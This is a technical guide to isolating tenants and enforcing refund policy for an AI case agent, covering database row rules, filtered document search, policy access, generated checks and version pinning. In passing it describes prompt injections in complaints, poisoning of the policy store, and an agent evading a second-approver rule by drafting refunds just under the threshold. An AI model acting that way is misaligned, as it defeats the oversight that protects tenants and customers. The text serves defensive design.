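Row-level security makes the database itself apply the tenant condition. According to Microsoft's *Row-level security*, the effect is the same as adding a condition to each query. If a tool asks for case 3117 in a run for tenant 12, the result is as follows:

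```
Query from the tool:
SELECT status FROM cases WHERE case_number = 3117

Query with the database's condition:
SELECT status FROM cases WHERE case_number = 3117
                           AND tenant_id = 12
```

In Microsoft SQL Server, a filter rule silently leaves out rows the requester isn't allowed to read, and a block rule rejects forbidden writes with an error. The refund system needs both, because a filter alone would stop the agent from reading tenant 17's cases but wouldn't stop a faulty tool from creating a refund draft under tenant 17.

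With silent filtering, an agent that requests another tenant's case gets the same empty result as it would for a case that doesn't exist. This reveals little to the agent, but it also leaves reviewers with no refusals to count. The tool server should log the requested case number so that a reviewer can check later whether it belonged to another tenant.

*Row Security Policies*, a page in the manual for the PostgreSQL database, explains that a table has no row rules until somebody adds them. If an administrator switches on row security for a table without rules, the table shows no rows, which is a safe default. However, superusers and accounts with a special bypass right always skip the rules, and the table's owner normally does too. The agent's tools should connect through an account that is none of these.

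PostgreSQL combines several rules on one table with "or" unless the administrator marks a rule as restrictive. If one rule shows the current tenant's cases and another shows all urgent cases, tenant 12 would see the urgent cases of all 40 tenants. The tenant rule should be restrictive, so that a row has to satisfy it whatever the other rules allow.

For teams that can't change the database, Baig and colleagues describe an alternative in which every query passes through one module of the application. The module accepts only queries from a builder that always adds the tenant condition, and it raises an error for anything else. The module's database account can still read every row, so code that uses the account without going through the module is not restricted to one tenant.

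| | Database | One application module |
|---|---|---|
| A developer forgets the tenant condition | The database adds it | The module adds it or stops with an error |
| Code goes around the intended path | The database refuses or filters | The code can read every tenant |
| Preparation | Rules or restricted views for each table | No change to the database |

The database is the better place to enforce the tenant boundary if the team controls it. The live hotel system used the module, and Baig and colleagues tried the database version only on a local copy. Their automated analysis of the server's code found no tool that read the database without going through the module. They also ran queries with one real user's entitlement, and none returned a row outside it.

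Row-level security is intended for systems where an intermediate application controls the queries, according to Microsoft's *limiting access to data using row level security* (2016). It is not meant for a hostile user who can write queries freely, since carefully written queries can reveal hidden values through the errors they cause. This is another reason to give the case agent fixed tools instead of letting it write its own database queries.

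Row rules leave two gaps that need separate checks. PostgreSQL ignores row rules when it checks for duplicate or linked records, so an error message can reveal that another tenant has a certain record. SQL Server doesn't automatically copy a table's rules to its history table, so if the refund system keeps earlier versions of each case, those versions need their own protection.

### Joins and missing tenant numbers

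A query often joins two tables, for example to show a case with its customer's address. A tenant condition on the cases table doesn't limit the customers table. In shared systems, a tenant's case doesn't always point to a customer in the same tenant, so the query can return a customer record from outside the tenant.

In the hotel database, about two fifths of the links between tables crossed a tenant boundary at least once. The worst link crossed in 15.72% of rows, because the hotels shared a guest registry and a booking at one hotel could point to a guest record that another had created. All the crossing records that Baig and colleagues inspected held a name and a telephone number. Another link from the same table crossed in only 0.0014% of rows, so a designer has to check each link rather than estimate the risk from one.

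The refund system would have the same problem if a customer bought from tenants 12 and 17 and the operator stored one shared customer record. Each tenant should instead have its own record of that customer, and the condition should cover both tables. This duplicates some data, and an address correction at one tenant won't update the other's record.

A tenant filter can also make query results incomplete. In one busy hotel table, more than three quarters of the rows had no tenant number, so the filter hid them from everyone. No data leaked, but any total from that table could be far too low. In the refund system, if an earlier refund had no tenant number, the lookup tool might return "0 euros" and the agent would draft the refund again. The operator should fill in missing tenant numbers before switching on the filter and make the column mandatory afterwards.

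### Reused connections

Opening a database connection takes time, so applications usually keep a pool of open connections and reuse them. If the tenant number stays on a connection after Ben's run, the next run to use that connection may read tenant 12's data, even if its query is correct.

In SQL Server, an application can store the tenant number in the session and mark it read-only. Microsoft states that nobody can then change the value until the connection returns to the pool. The designer needs to confirm that the pool clears the value, because the next run might otherwise inherit it. MySQL, the database behind the hotel system, has no read-only setting for session values that an application sets.

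Baig and colleagues avoided the problem by opening a new connection for every request. This added 638 milliseconds, while a typical query takes about 30. They measured this over a private network link, so the delay would be shorter for an application next to its database. They now think it would be better to reuse connections and reset the tenant each time, but they haven't built this. In the refund system, the software should set the tenant from the run's token before the first query and stop if that fails.

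### The cost of checking several tenants

A database can quickly check a condition that names one tenant, because an index on the tenant column leads straight to the right rows. Checking a list of tenants can be slower, because some ways of testing whether a row's tenant is on the list wrap the column in a function, which prevents efficient use of the index. In the hotel database, one such test with three tenants on the list took 5.8 seconds. Rewriting it to look up each tenant in turn reduced this to 0.1 seconds. The rewrite helped only where the tenant column had an index, as it did in about four fifths of the tables.

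The application module had a different problem. Its query time jumped when the number of tenants on the list went from 10 to 15:

| Tenants on the list | Application module, seconds | Database views, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.38 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| 15 | 10.01 | Not measured |
| 20 | 10.12 | 1.55 |

At 15 tenants, the database stopped using the tenant index and chose a slower query plan. Baig and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an index combining the tenant ID with the deleted-row flag. They couldn't test whether adding one would fix the problem because they had only a read-only copy of the database. The threshold will differ in other databases, so a designer should test with the largest number of tenants any user has.

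Binding a run to one tenant avoids the long lists but doesn't guarantee speed. The module took longer with one tenant than with three because the database used yet another query plan. The stronger protection was also faster in this system.

Three of the four authors work for Fandaqah, the company that runs the hotel system. This is a reason for caution about the favourable results, though the paper also reports several of the system's faults. The authors share their data only on request. The measurements come from one database, and the security test on live data comes from one user. Nobody has compared the design with a rival on the same data.

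### An example from a shipped product

Snowflake, a company that sells a cloud database, offers a way to fix the tenant before an agent starts work. In Snowflake's *Multi-tenancy for Cortex Agents*, the procedure is:

1. The customer's application starts the agent and supplies a value, such as the tenant number, marked as immutable.
2. Snowflake attaches the value to the database session before it runs any query the agent has written.
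3. A rule on each table compares the value with the row and returns only the rows that match.

The agent's queries, code and tools can't change the value the application supplies during the session. An application can supply more than one value, so the refund system could supply both the tenant and the case number to make the table return a single case.

The protection depends on the customer configuring it correctly. If a developer forgets to mark the value as immutable, the agent's own queries might change it, and if an administrator forgets the rule on one table, the value has no effect there. Snowflake advises testing the rules outside the agent first. The page is product documentation and includes no measurements of leakage.

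### Searching documents

Many agents find information through a search that ranks documents by how closely they match a question, regardless of who may read them. A complaint in tenant 17's files about a broken kettle may match a question from tenant 12 better than anything in tenant 12's own files.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, express the remedy as a second condition. From a shared collection $D$, a search for question $q$ by requester $u$ should return

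$$\{\, d \in D : \text{relevance}(q, d) > \theta \;\text{ and }\; P(u, d) = \text{permit} \,\}$$

where $\theta$ is the minimum relevance and $P$ is the access rule. In the refund system, $u$ has to stand for the run. If it stood for Ben, the search would cover all three of his tenants again.

A test of the access condition used 300 documents divided among three invented tenants: finance, engineering and legal. In 300 probes for each setup, a user from one tenant asked for another tenant's documents. At least one forbidden passage was returned in 98 to 100% of the probes without the condition and in none with it. The test also included 90 prompt injections, which obtained other tenants' data in 62 to 80% of attempts without the condition and in none with it.

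The high figure comes from probes designed to request documents that belonged to someone else, in a search that had no restriction to block them, so it doesn't estimate how often companies leak data. The zero figure is more useful, because the access condition works outside the model and doesn't depend on which model a company uses.

The condition added about 19 milliseconds to a search, including 14 to contact the login service. A user would hardly notice this delay because the model itself took several seconds to answer. Moving control of the agent's steps from the user's software to the server added about three seconds. That move matters because a user who controls the software could otherwise skip the protected search and call an unprotected one.

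The software has to filter by tenant during the search. If it first picks the best matches from all tenants and then removes the forbidden ones, other tenants' documents can fill most of the list. In one test, filtering after the search found the right passages every time among 100, but only 0.2% of the time among 50,000. A list of 25 letters drawn evenly from 40 tenants would contain fewer than one from tenant 12 on average. No data leaks, but the agent may wrongly conclude that a document doesn't exist. Arceo and Narsing recommend search databases that apply the tenant condition as they search.

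Both work at Red Hat, a business software company, and they tested their design in OGX, the open-source framework where they had implemented it. They used a simple stand-in for the login service and assumed that every document was labelled with its correct owner and that the label could not be changed. That assumption may not hold in a real system. If an import labels tenant 17's letters as tenant 12's, a search for tenant 12 will return them and every later check will pass.

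The alternative is to give each tenant its own search collection and its own copy of each model. With 40 tenants and two models, the operator would have to run 80 copies instead of two. Arceo and Narsing argue that tenants can share a model safely if only permitted documents reach it. This covers what the model reads during a run, but an operator that trains a shared model on tenants' cases could still expose those cases to other tenants.

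### Conversation memory and shared services

Suppose Ben uses one chat for all his work. He finishes a case for tenant 12 and starts one for tenant 17. The new run has the right token, but the earlier customer's letter is still in the conversation, and the agent could quote it in a reply. No database rule would stop this, because the agent doesn't need to read the letter again.

Each refund run should therefore start with an empty conversation. If a run has to pause overnight, the system can save its notes under the tenant and case number and check both before loading the notes. Summaries need the same treatment, because a summary of a private letter is still private. Arceo and Narsing recommend storing conversations by tenant and checking access at every turn, but their experiments measured search rather than memory.

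Caches, which store earlier results for reuse, can also leak data between tenants. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of agent security, describes leaks from caches that several tenants share for model requests. It recommends that the model service, the search and the cache all check a token naming the tenant before returning anything. A translation that the refund system caches for tenant 12 should be invisible to tenant 17, even if both submit the same letter.

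Tests that only question the agent will miss some of these paths. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) reports that no attack prompt obtained another tenant's data from its system. The test covered only attacks made through conversation, not those using stolen database credentials or shared logs. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes an attack, demonstrated by researchers, in which data passed between separate accounts through an internal service that the accounts shared. OpenAI has since closed that path.

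A boundary can also fail without an attack. Asana, a maker of project management software, discovered a bug on 4 June 2025 in the server that connects AI applications to its data. According to UpGuard (2025), users of that connection may have been able to see other organisations' information, and Asana took the server offline. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* puts the exposure at about a month. Each user's permissions still limited which kinds of records they could see, but did not confine them to their own organisation. An operator that adds an agent connection to an established system should repeat its tenant isolation tests on the new connection.

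## Limiting which policies an agent can read

An agent run that stays inside its tenant can still read too much, because the tenant's policy store holds far more than one refund requires. Designers can easily forget to limit which policies an agent can read, since policies look like instructions for the agent rather than data to protect.

The store holds other tenants' terms, unpublished drafts, fraud rules and superseded versions, and the case agent needs none of them. If the agent can read them, it could disclose them. For example, if tenant 12 has drafted a cut in late-delivery refunds for next month, mentioning it in a reply could prompt a rush of claims. The agent could also follow the wrong text, such as version 7 of the refund policy, which has the old 200-euro limit.

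An agent could also exploit the policies it reads. Suppose refund drafts above 80 euros go to a second approver. An agent that has read this rule and is trying to get refunds approved could draft them at 79 euros. This risk is an inference from how agents worked around errors in the tool-choice experiments, not a measured result.

Extra documents can also make a model read the right one less accurately. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz et al., 2025) tested how well GPT-4o could find the sentences in an airline's policy that apply to each tool. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its picks that were right with the share of the right sentences it found, was 0.80. Adding irrelevant policies lowered the score to between 0.65 and 0.73. Irrelevant policies may affect newer models less, but a refund run still doesn't need them.

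### Who reads what

Policy editors need drafts and history, because they write the next version and have to explain old decisions. Case handlers need the current policies for casework. The case agent needs only the documents that the workflow attaches to its run, which in the role as written so far means the refund policy. The agent also writes the reply to the customer, so the designer should add the tenant's letter policy, which covers tone and required wording. Approvers check the amount and the reply against the same two documents.

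| Principal | What it can read | Stored versions |
|---|---|---|
| An account with no tenant limit | Every version of every tenant's policies | 24,000 |
| Policy editor | Drafts, current versions and history for one tenant | 600 |
| Case handler | Current policies for casework | 60 at most |
| Approver | The documents behind a draft | 2 per draft |
| Case agent | The documents attached to its run | 2 |

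The run can read 1/300 of its tenant's store and 1/12,000 of the whole store. Over a day, this limit also restricts the agent's total reading more than the limit on cases does. In 160 runs, the agent reads 160 cases but only the same two documents, provided the runs use the same versions.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su et al., 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for personal assistants. A long-lived agent keeps the user's profile, and a filter passes only what the task requires to a short-lived agent, which the system discards afterwards. That filter learns from experience what to pass on, but the refund workflow can use a fixed list because every run needs the same two documents.

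### An interface with nothing to choose

A policy store usually offers tools like the first three below. The case agent should get only the last one.

```
read_policy(policy_id, version)
search_policies(text)
list_policies()

read_run_policies()
```

If the agent can call `read_policy`, an instruction hidden in a complaint can make it request the fraud rules or version 7. The server can refuse such requests, but this requires a correct access entry for each of the tenant's 600 versions. If an editor forgets to restrict a new draft, the agent can read it. Lists and search results also leak information through titles, since "Refund cuts from January" reveals the plan even if the agent can't open the document.

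`read_run_policies` has no arguments. The server identifies the run from its token and returns the two attached documents, in the versions the workflow selected. A manipulated agent can call the tool repeatedly but will always get the same text.

Agents seem to call such a tool reliably when told to. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested six models that could read a company policy only through a tool. Across two scenarios, the agents fetched the policy in 179 of 180 trials. To avoid relying on the tool call, the workflow could instead put the policy text into the agent's instructions at the start.

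Limiting which policies an agent can read makes it less flexible. If a late-delivery complaint turns out to be a warranty claim, the agent can't look up the warranty policy. It has to pass the case to a clerk, who can restart it as a warranty case with different documents attached.

### Refusals that reveal too much

An agent recovers better from a refusal if it learns the reason. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports tests on five Qwen models of a system that checks each tool call against formally written rules. The models repeated fewer blocked calls when the refusal included an explanation than when it was a bare denial, and four of the five also completed more tasks.

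Explaining a refusal to an agent discloses the rule behind it. The system that Stettler and colleagues tested answers a forbidden call with a list of the tools the agent may use, which is harmless if the agent already knows the list. Similarly, a refusal based on a policy should cite only text the agent can read. For example, "The amount exceeds the 100-euro limit in the refund policy" is acceptable because the limit is in the attached document. The log can record the full reason for reviewers to read.

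An agent can work out a secret threshold from refusals alone, even if the software never explains them. If the software refuses every draft above a hidden limit between 1 and 100 euros, an agent can find the limit to the euro in seven attempts, because each answer halves the range and $2^7 = 128$. To keep a rule secret, the software should accept a draft that breaks it, return the usual confirmation and send the case to an investigator without telling the agent.

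If clerks or other agents do have a general policy tool, it should respond to a request for a forbidden document as if the document didn't exist, as the database does when it silently filters out forbidden cases.

### Copies of the policy text

Access rules on the store don't protect copies of policies kept elsewhere. A shared cache has to separate policies by tenant, as it does translations, and also by version. If it ignored the version, it could keep serving version 7 after the workflow has attached version 8.

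Search indexes split documents into passages, and a passage can lose the heading that marks it as a draft or as superseded. Someone who searches for "late delivery limit" may then see "up to 200 euros" with no warning. The case agent has no search tool, but clerks and other agents may share an index, so each passage must keep the status and access rules of its source document. The operator also has to remove a passage from the index when an editor restricts that document.

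The agent also copies policy text into the reason it gives the approver and into its reply to the customer. Zhang and colleagues propose a filter that checks an agent's output before anything else uses it. Such a filter can catch a sentence copied word for word, but a paraphrase is harder to detect. The approver reads the reply before it is sent, but a tired approver may miss a sentence that discloses an internal rule. The safest course is to attach only documents that would do little harm if a customer read them, and to move anything more sensitive out of the refund policy.

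### Can an agent obey rules it cannot see?

An agent can't apply a rule it can't read, so hiding rules to keep them secret may make its work worse. In an early experiment, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested customer service agents with and without the written policy. Without it, GPT-4o's success rate on airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, because an agent can't guess rules such as a baggage allowance that depends on cabin and membership tier. On retail tasks it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, because the shop's rules were close to common sense.

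The agent must see any rule that affects what it writes, such as the 100-euro limit, the definition of a late delivery and the required wording of an apology. If the software enforced the limit without showing it to the agent, the agent could draft an offer of 150 euros, get a refusal and have to try again.

Other rules take effect only after the agent has finished. Suppose the tenant sends a case to an investigator if the customer has made more than three claims in 90 days. The agent drafts the same refund and letter either way. The enforcement point then counts the claims and redirects the draft if necessary, so only the enforcement point needs access to the limit. This wastes an occasional draft, but the redirect happens before the customer receives a promise that the tenant would have to withdraw.

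Keeping the threshold secret adds only a little protection, since a patient fraudster can work it out from which claims take longer. The software has to enforce the threshold whether or not it is secret.

### How often agents follow what they read

τ-bench set the pattern for most later tests. A model plays a customer, the agent has a policy and a set of tools, and the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one. Because a company needs the right result every time, Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that $k$ attempts at a task all succeed. For a task with $c$ successes in $n$ attempts, they estimate it as

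$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and then average over tasks. A task that succeeds in three of four attempts scores 0.75 for $k=1$, 0.5 for $k=2$ and 0 for $k=4$. In 2024, GPT-4o, the best model tested, completed 61% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks on a single attempt. Its retail score for eight attempts was below 25%. Those figures are now history.

More recent models do better, but not consistently. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) ran 50 airline tasks from the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, four times each with the policy in the agent's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all four attempts on 72% of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 48% and GPT 5.4 on 46%. The models were much better at refusing forbidden requests (75 to 96% of such tasks) than at carrying out permitted ones correctly (19 to 50%).

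These scores measure only roughly how well an agent follows the rules, because it can fail a task through bad arithmetic or pass while breaking a rule. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can process a return without the customer's confirmation and still pass if the final database is correct.

Counting violations directly is more informative. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) checked every change that an agent running on a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model made to the airline's records. When the agent had the policy in its instructions but nothing enforced it, 66.3% of the changes broke a clause. The figure drops to 36.8% if one customer confirmation may cover several changes, so it depends heavily on how strictly one reads a single clause.

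The test by Stettler and colleagues most closely resembles the refund system. After a service outage, the agent had to open a ticket, offer a 30-day extension and then offer a credit. It could pay a refund only if the customer had declined both offers. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. When the policy was only guidance, the agents paid too early in 32 of 90 trials. When software enforced the order of steps, they paid too early in none of 60 trials. The researchers work for Skilder, which sells such a system, and they tested a simulation of it, but a plain gateway with the same rule also prevented every early payment, so the result doesn't depend on their product.

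Agents sometimes appear to disobey a policy because it is incomplete or ambiguous. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) identifies 15 gaps or ambiguities in the τ²-bench airline policy and two in the retail policy. For example, the airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets any customer change cabin, so it isn't clear whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. Three models succeeded on 37% of attempts at the seven affected tasks and 51% at the others. Ambiguity explains only some of the failures, since leaving out those seven tasks raises GPT-5's overall score only from 60.0% to 64.5%.

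The two retail ambiguities didn't affect any tasks, because the retail tools block the disputed actions. The refund policy probably has similar gaps. For example, "One refund per late delivery" doesn't specify how many refunds are due when an order arrives in two late parcels. A clerk would ask a manager, but an agent will pick an interpretation, perhaps a different one each time. An editor who turns the clause into a check has to choose one interpretation.

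### Turning policy text into checks

ToolGuard, the system that Zwerdling and colleagues built at IBM, produces checks from a policy document in four steps:

1. A model links each sentence of the policy to the tools it affects. "Refunds for late delivery go up to 100 euros" would go with the drafting tool.
2. The model writes examples of requests that comply with the sentence and requests that violate it.
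3. A model writes code for the check and revises it until it handles the examples correctly or reaches a limit on attempts.
4. When the agent calls the tool, the code runs first. If it finds a violation, it blocks the call and tells the agent why.

On 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden, ToolGuard raised the single-attempt success rate from 45.0% to 68.5%. It raised the success rate over ten attempts from 22.7% to 50.0%, while showing the agent the policy again before every action raised that rate only to 27.3%.

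The generated checks need review because the model that did best at the first step still missed about a fifth of the relevant sentences, and the code from the fully automatic process passed 75% of the researchers' hand-written tests. A faulty check can also do harm. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard on newer models and compared it with their own PolicyGuard, in which a second model reads the whole conversation before each change. The table shows the percentage of airline tasks that succeeded in all four attempts.

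| Model | Policy text only | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46 | 52 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 58 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 44 | 60 |

ToolGuard made two models worse because it blocked legitimate changes. Kang and colleagues also say that about two thirds of the airline's requirements concern the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed a booking, and that ToolGuard's checks can't access the conversation. Zwerdling and colleagues describe checks that can access the chat history, which contradicts that last claim.

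PolicyGuard can judge such requirements, but its verifier is a model and can make mistakes. It also writes its own explanations to the agent, so a designer should keep secret thresholds out of its instructions. *PolicyGuide* (2026) criticises PolicyGuard for judging one action at a time without keeping track of the workflow. That matters less in the refund system, where the workflow software already tracks the steps.

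NOMOS uses a model only to prepare the rules, which ordinary software then enforces. Yu and colleagues found that 37% of the airline candidate rules the model wrote and 13% of the retail ones had structural defects that made them unusable. One retail rule blocked every tool, including the login tools, until the customer had logged in. Simple automatic tests caught these defects. With the finished rules, the share of airline changes that broke a clause fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the share of retail changes that did so fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

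A rule can also work as written but fail to enforce the policy it came from. A telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. The refund department can test a new check on last month's cases in the same way before switching it on.

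Strict rules can lower task completion rates. On simulated banking tasks without an attack, NOMOS lowered the rate from 79.2% to 70.8%. On tasks in the messaging service Slack, one correction stopped the last successful attacks but reduced the completion rate from 57.1% to 14.3%. The refund system is closer to the banking case because its tools and single payment type are fixed.

NOMOS bases its decisions on tool results and what the user says, and ignores the agent's own claims. The refund system should be stricter because its user is a customer who may be lying. It should use the courier's record, rather than the complaint, to check whether a delivery was late.

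*LEANGUARD* reports that agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without its checks and none with them. The same formal rules both blocked the calls and defined which calls were forbidden, so this result shows that the enforcement works but not that the rules express what the original policy meant.

### Which clauses to leave to text

The software should enforce a clause if breaking it could cost money, expose private data or have irreversible effects, and if the software can check compliance using trusted records. Clauses about tone and judgement can stay as text, because an approver reads the result. If a clause is important but requires judgement, a person should make the decision.

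| Clause | Does the agent read it? | What applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds go up to 100 euros | Yes | The drafting tool |
| Total refunds never exceed the price paid | Yes | The drafting tool and the payment service |
| The parcel must be at least five days late | Yes | A check on the courier's record |
| Apologise and explain the amount plainly | Yes | The agent, with the approver as reader |
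| Offer less if the delay caused little trouble | Yes | The agent, within the limit, and the approver |
| Injury claims go to a manager | Yes | The agent flags them and a person decides |
| More than three claims in 90 days go to an investigator | No | The workflow software |

The second clause needs two checks because the total can change after the first check. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how steps that each comply with the rules can break one together. In one of its invented examples, an agent may spend 100 dollars per purchase and 250 per day. It makes three purchases of 90 dollars, which together exceed the daily limit. In the refund system, two complaints about the same 150-euro order could start two runs on the same morning. Each would find that nothing had been refunded yet and could draft a refund of 100 euros. Only a check on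 the total at the moment of payment would stop the second refund from bringing the total above the price of the order.

A structured design can help an agent follow the clauses that remain as text. *Beyond IVR* (2026) tested agents in 703 support conversations and found that a more structured design let the smaller GPT-4o-mini outperform GPT-4o. Both models are old, but the result suggests that giving the agent one step at a time, as the refund workflow does, may matter as much as choosing a stronger model.

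### Who may write the policy

The agent is supposed to obey the refund policy, so anyone who can edit it can instruct the agent without any deception. Zhang and colleagues list poisoning an agent's knowledge base as a known attack.

A policy edit also puts more money at risk than a malicious complaint, because it affects every run. Adding a sentence such as "always offer the maximum" to the refund policy exposes the whole day's 16,000 euros. The approvers might not stop the inflated refunds, because they check each draft against the same altered policy.

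The software should therefore require one editor to write a version and another to publish it, even though both hold the same role. The second editor should see exactly what changed, in the plain text that the agent will receive, because a word processor file can contain comments or white text that a person never notices. The policy should also be self-contained. If it tells the agent to follow the courier's terms on a web page, whoever edits that page can change the agent's instructions, so an editor should copy the relevant terms into the policy instead.

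Limits enforced by a tool reduce the damage from a bad policy edit, provided they don't change along with the policy text. If someone raises the limit in the policy to 900 euros, the drafting tool will still reject anything above 100 euros. But a tenant loses this protection if it uses a system like ToolGuard or NOMOS to regenerate its checks after every edit, because the new check would also allow 900 euros. Someone other than the policy's author should approve each changed check before it takes effect. NOMOS makes this review easier by storing the original policy sentence with every rule for comparison.

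## Fixing the policy version for each run

Even a well-intentioned policy edit causes problems if it takes effect during a run. The agent may have read the old text while the drafting tool enforces the new limit, and the approver may see either version. Pinning the run to one version prevents this, as long as every step from the agent's first read to the payment uses that version.

### The procedure

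1. When an editor publishes a version, the policy store locks it. Nobody can alter it afterwards, so correcting a typo in version 7 means publishing version 8.
2. When a run starts, the server looks up which version of each attached policy is in force. The agent has no say in this.
3. The server writes each policy's name, version number and content hash into the run record, which the agent can't edit.
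4. Whenever the agent reads its policies, the server returns the versions in the run record, whatever editors have published since.
5. The enforcement point applies the checks that belong to those same versions.
6. It logs the version and hash with every decision, including refusals.

A content hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. If anyone changes even a comma, the text's fingerprint no longer matches the recorded one. The version number alone isn't enough, because someone could change the text without changing the number. *ETDI* (2025) gives an example with a software tool. A user approves "Daily Wallpaper v1.0", and its provider then changes it to search the user's documents for financial keywords and upload them. The version number stays the same, so nobody has to approve the tool again. An administrator with write access to the policy store could alter version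 7 of a policy in the same way. The hash exposes the change as long as the administrator can't also edit the run records.

Each version should contain both the policy text and the checks that enforce it. *Policy Bundle Schema and Approval Contract*, a practitioner's guide, also recommends releasing related rules together under one version and naming that version in each approval record. Version 8 would consist of the sentence "up to 100 euros" and the check `amount <= 100`. The store shouldn't activate it until reviewers have approved both, or the agent could read one limit while the tool enforces another.

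The record for a run on case 3117 could look like this, with shortened hashes:

```json
{
  "run": "R-5821",
  "tenant": 12,
  "case": 3117,
  "started": "09:00",
  "policies": [
    { "name": "refund", "version": 7, "sha256": "5f1c...e2" },
    { "name": "letter", "version": 3, "sha256": "a07b...91" }
  ]
}
```

In pseudocode, the server does the following:

```
start_run(case):
    for name in ["refund", "letter"]:
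        found = versions of name in force for this tenant
        if found is not exactly one version:
            pass the case to a clerk and stop
        save name, found.number, hash(found) in the run record

load_pinned(run, name):
    package = the stored version named in the run record
    if hash(package) != the hash in the run record:
        stop the run and alert the operator
    return package

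read_run_policies(run):
    return load_pinned(run, "refund").text,
           load_pinned(run, "letter").text

draft_refund(run, amount):
    package = load_pinned(run, "refund")
    in one database transaction:
        decision = package.check(amount, current order record)
        log run, amount, package.number, hash(package), decision
        if decision is "allow": save the draft
```

The approver's screen and the payment service also call `load_pinned`, so everyone who handles the draft works from version 7.

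### Which version is in force

The newest version isn't always the one in force. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) separates the date when a rule becomes available from the date when it applies. If an editor publishes version 8 on 20 December for use from 1 January, a server that picks the highest number will cut refunds 12 days early. Each version $v$ therefore needs a start and an end, and at the relevant time $t$ exactly one version should satisfy

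$$\text{start}(v) \le t < \text{end}(v)$$

Badly written transition rules can leave a case with no applicable version. Suppose version 7 covers complaints received up to 31 December, and version 8 covers orders placed from 1 January. A January complaint about a December order falls under neither. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) handles such a case by pausing it until someone resolves which rule applies. The refund system should do the same, because a guess by the server would be as arbitrary as one by the agent.

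The tenant also has to decide what $t$ means. The simplest choice is the moment the run starts, but if a run under version 7 crashes and its replacement starts after version 8 takes effect, the customer's refund falls by 50 euros. The workflow can prevent this by copying the failed run's versions to its replacement. Alternatively, $t$ can be the date of the complaint, which also stops a clerk from rushing or delaying a case to get a particular limit. However, old versions then stay in use longer, because some complaints wait weeks for attention.

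The agent must not apply the rule that selects the policy version, whichever rule the system uses. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) gives this job to trusted software. In its design, the agent may propose extra restrictions on its own action, but it can't select the policy version or loosen the mandatory rules.

### A 150-euro claim while the policy changes

Suppose the customer in case 3117 claims 150 euros for a late parcel, on an order that cost more. When the run starts, version 7 of the policy is in force and allows up to 200 euros. Two minutes later, an editor publishes version 8, which has a limit of 100 euros. The tenant uses the version in force when the run starts, so the 200-euro limit still applies.

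| Time | Event | System that reads the latest version | System that pins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The run starts | Stores no version | Pins version 7 |
| 09:01 | The agent reads the policy | Up to 200 euros | Up to 200 euros |
| 09:02 | Version 8 takes effect | Applies to every run | Applies to new runs |
| 09:03 | The agent drafts 150 euros | Refused under version 8 | Allowed under version 7 |
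| 09:04 | The agent reads the policy again | Up to 100 euros | Up to 200 euros |
| 09:05 | The agent finishes | Drafts 100 euros | Keeps its draft of 150 euros |
| 13:00 | The approver checks the draft | Compares it with version 8 | Compares it with version 7 |

Without the pin, the agent's conversation contains two contradictory limits, and the agent could quote either in its reply to the customer. If the editor had published version 8 at noon, the 150-euro draft would have passed at 09:03, and at 13:00 the approver would have rejected it and blamed the agent. With the pin, the customer gets 150 euros. Another customer who has the same claim but whose run starts at 09:03 gets 100 euros, because the tool refuses anything higher. That may seem unfair to the second customer, but the run records show why the amounts differ.

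The pin also keeps the agent from choosing the more generous version. In a run that started under version 8, the drafting tool rejects an amount of 150 euros even if a letter persuades the agent to apply the old limit.

Most runs affected by a new policy version are drafts waiting for approval. At 160 runs in an eight-hour day, 20 start every hour. If the agent takes five minutes per run, it is working on fewer than two, on average, when an editor publishes a version. If drafts wait four hours for an approver, about 80 are waiting at that time. A system that pins the version for the agent but shows approvers the latest one would therefore miss most of the affected runs.

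### When the check and the action are far apart

The rejected draft is a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, in which a program checks something and then acts on the result after that thing has changed. Agents are prone to it because a model needs time to process what it has read. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), which studies agents that operate web browsers, says the delay can last seconds and sometimes longer. It attributes the fault to agents having no way to check a web page and act on it in a single step.

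Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, made the first study of the fault in language-model agents. They took 66 tasks from AgentDojo that need at least two tool calls and judged by hand that 56 could go wrong if something changed between calls. They then tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
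- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls caught 14% of the vulnerable sequences the agent produced.
- Merging two calls into one tool cut the average gap between them, in the messaging tasks, from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three defences, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% seems low given that the 66 tasks produced 55 vulnerable plans. It may include only what the monitor caught, since 14% of 55 is about eight, and eight is 12% of 66. The 8% therefore doesn't reliably measure the remaining risk.

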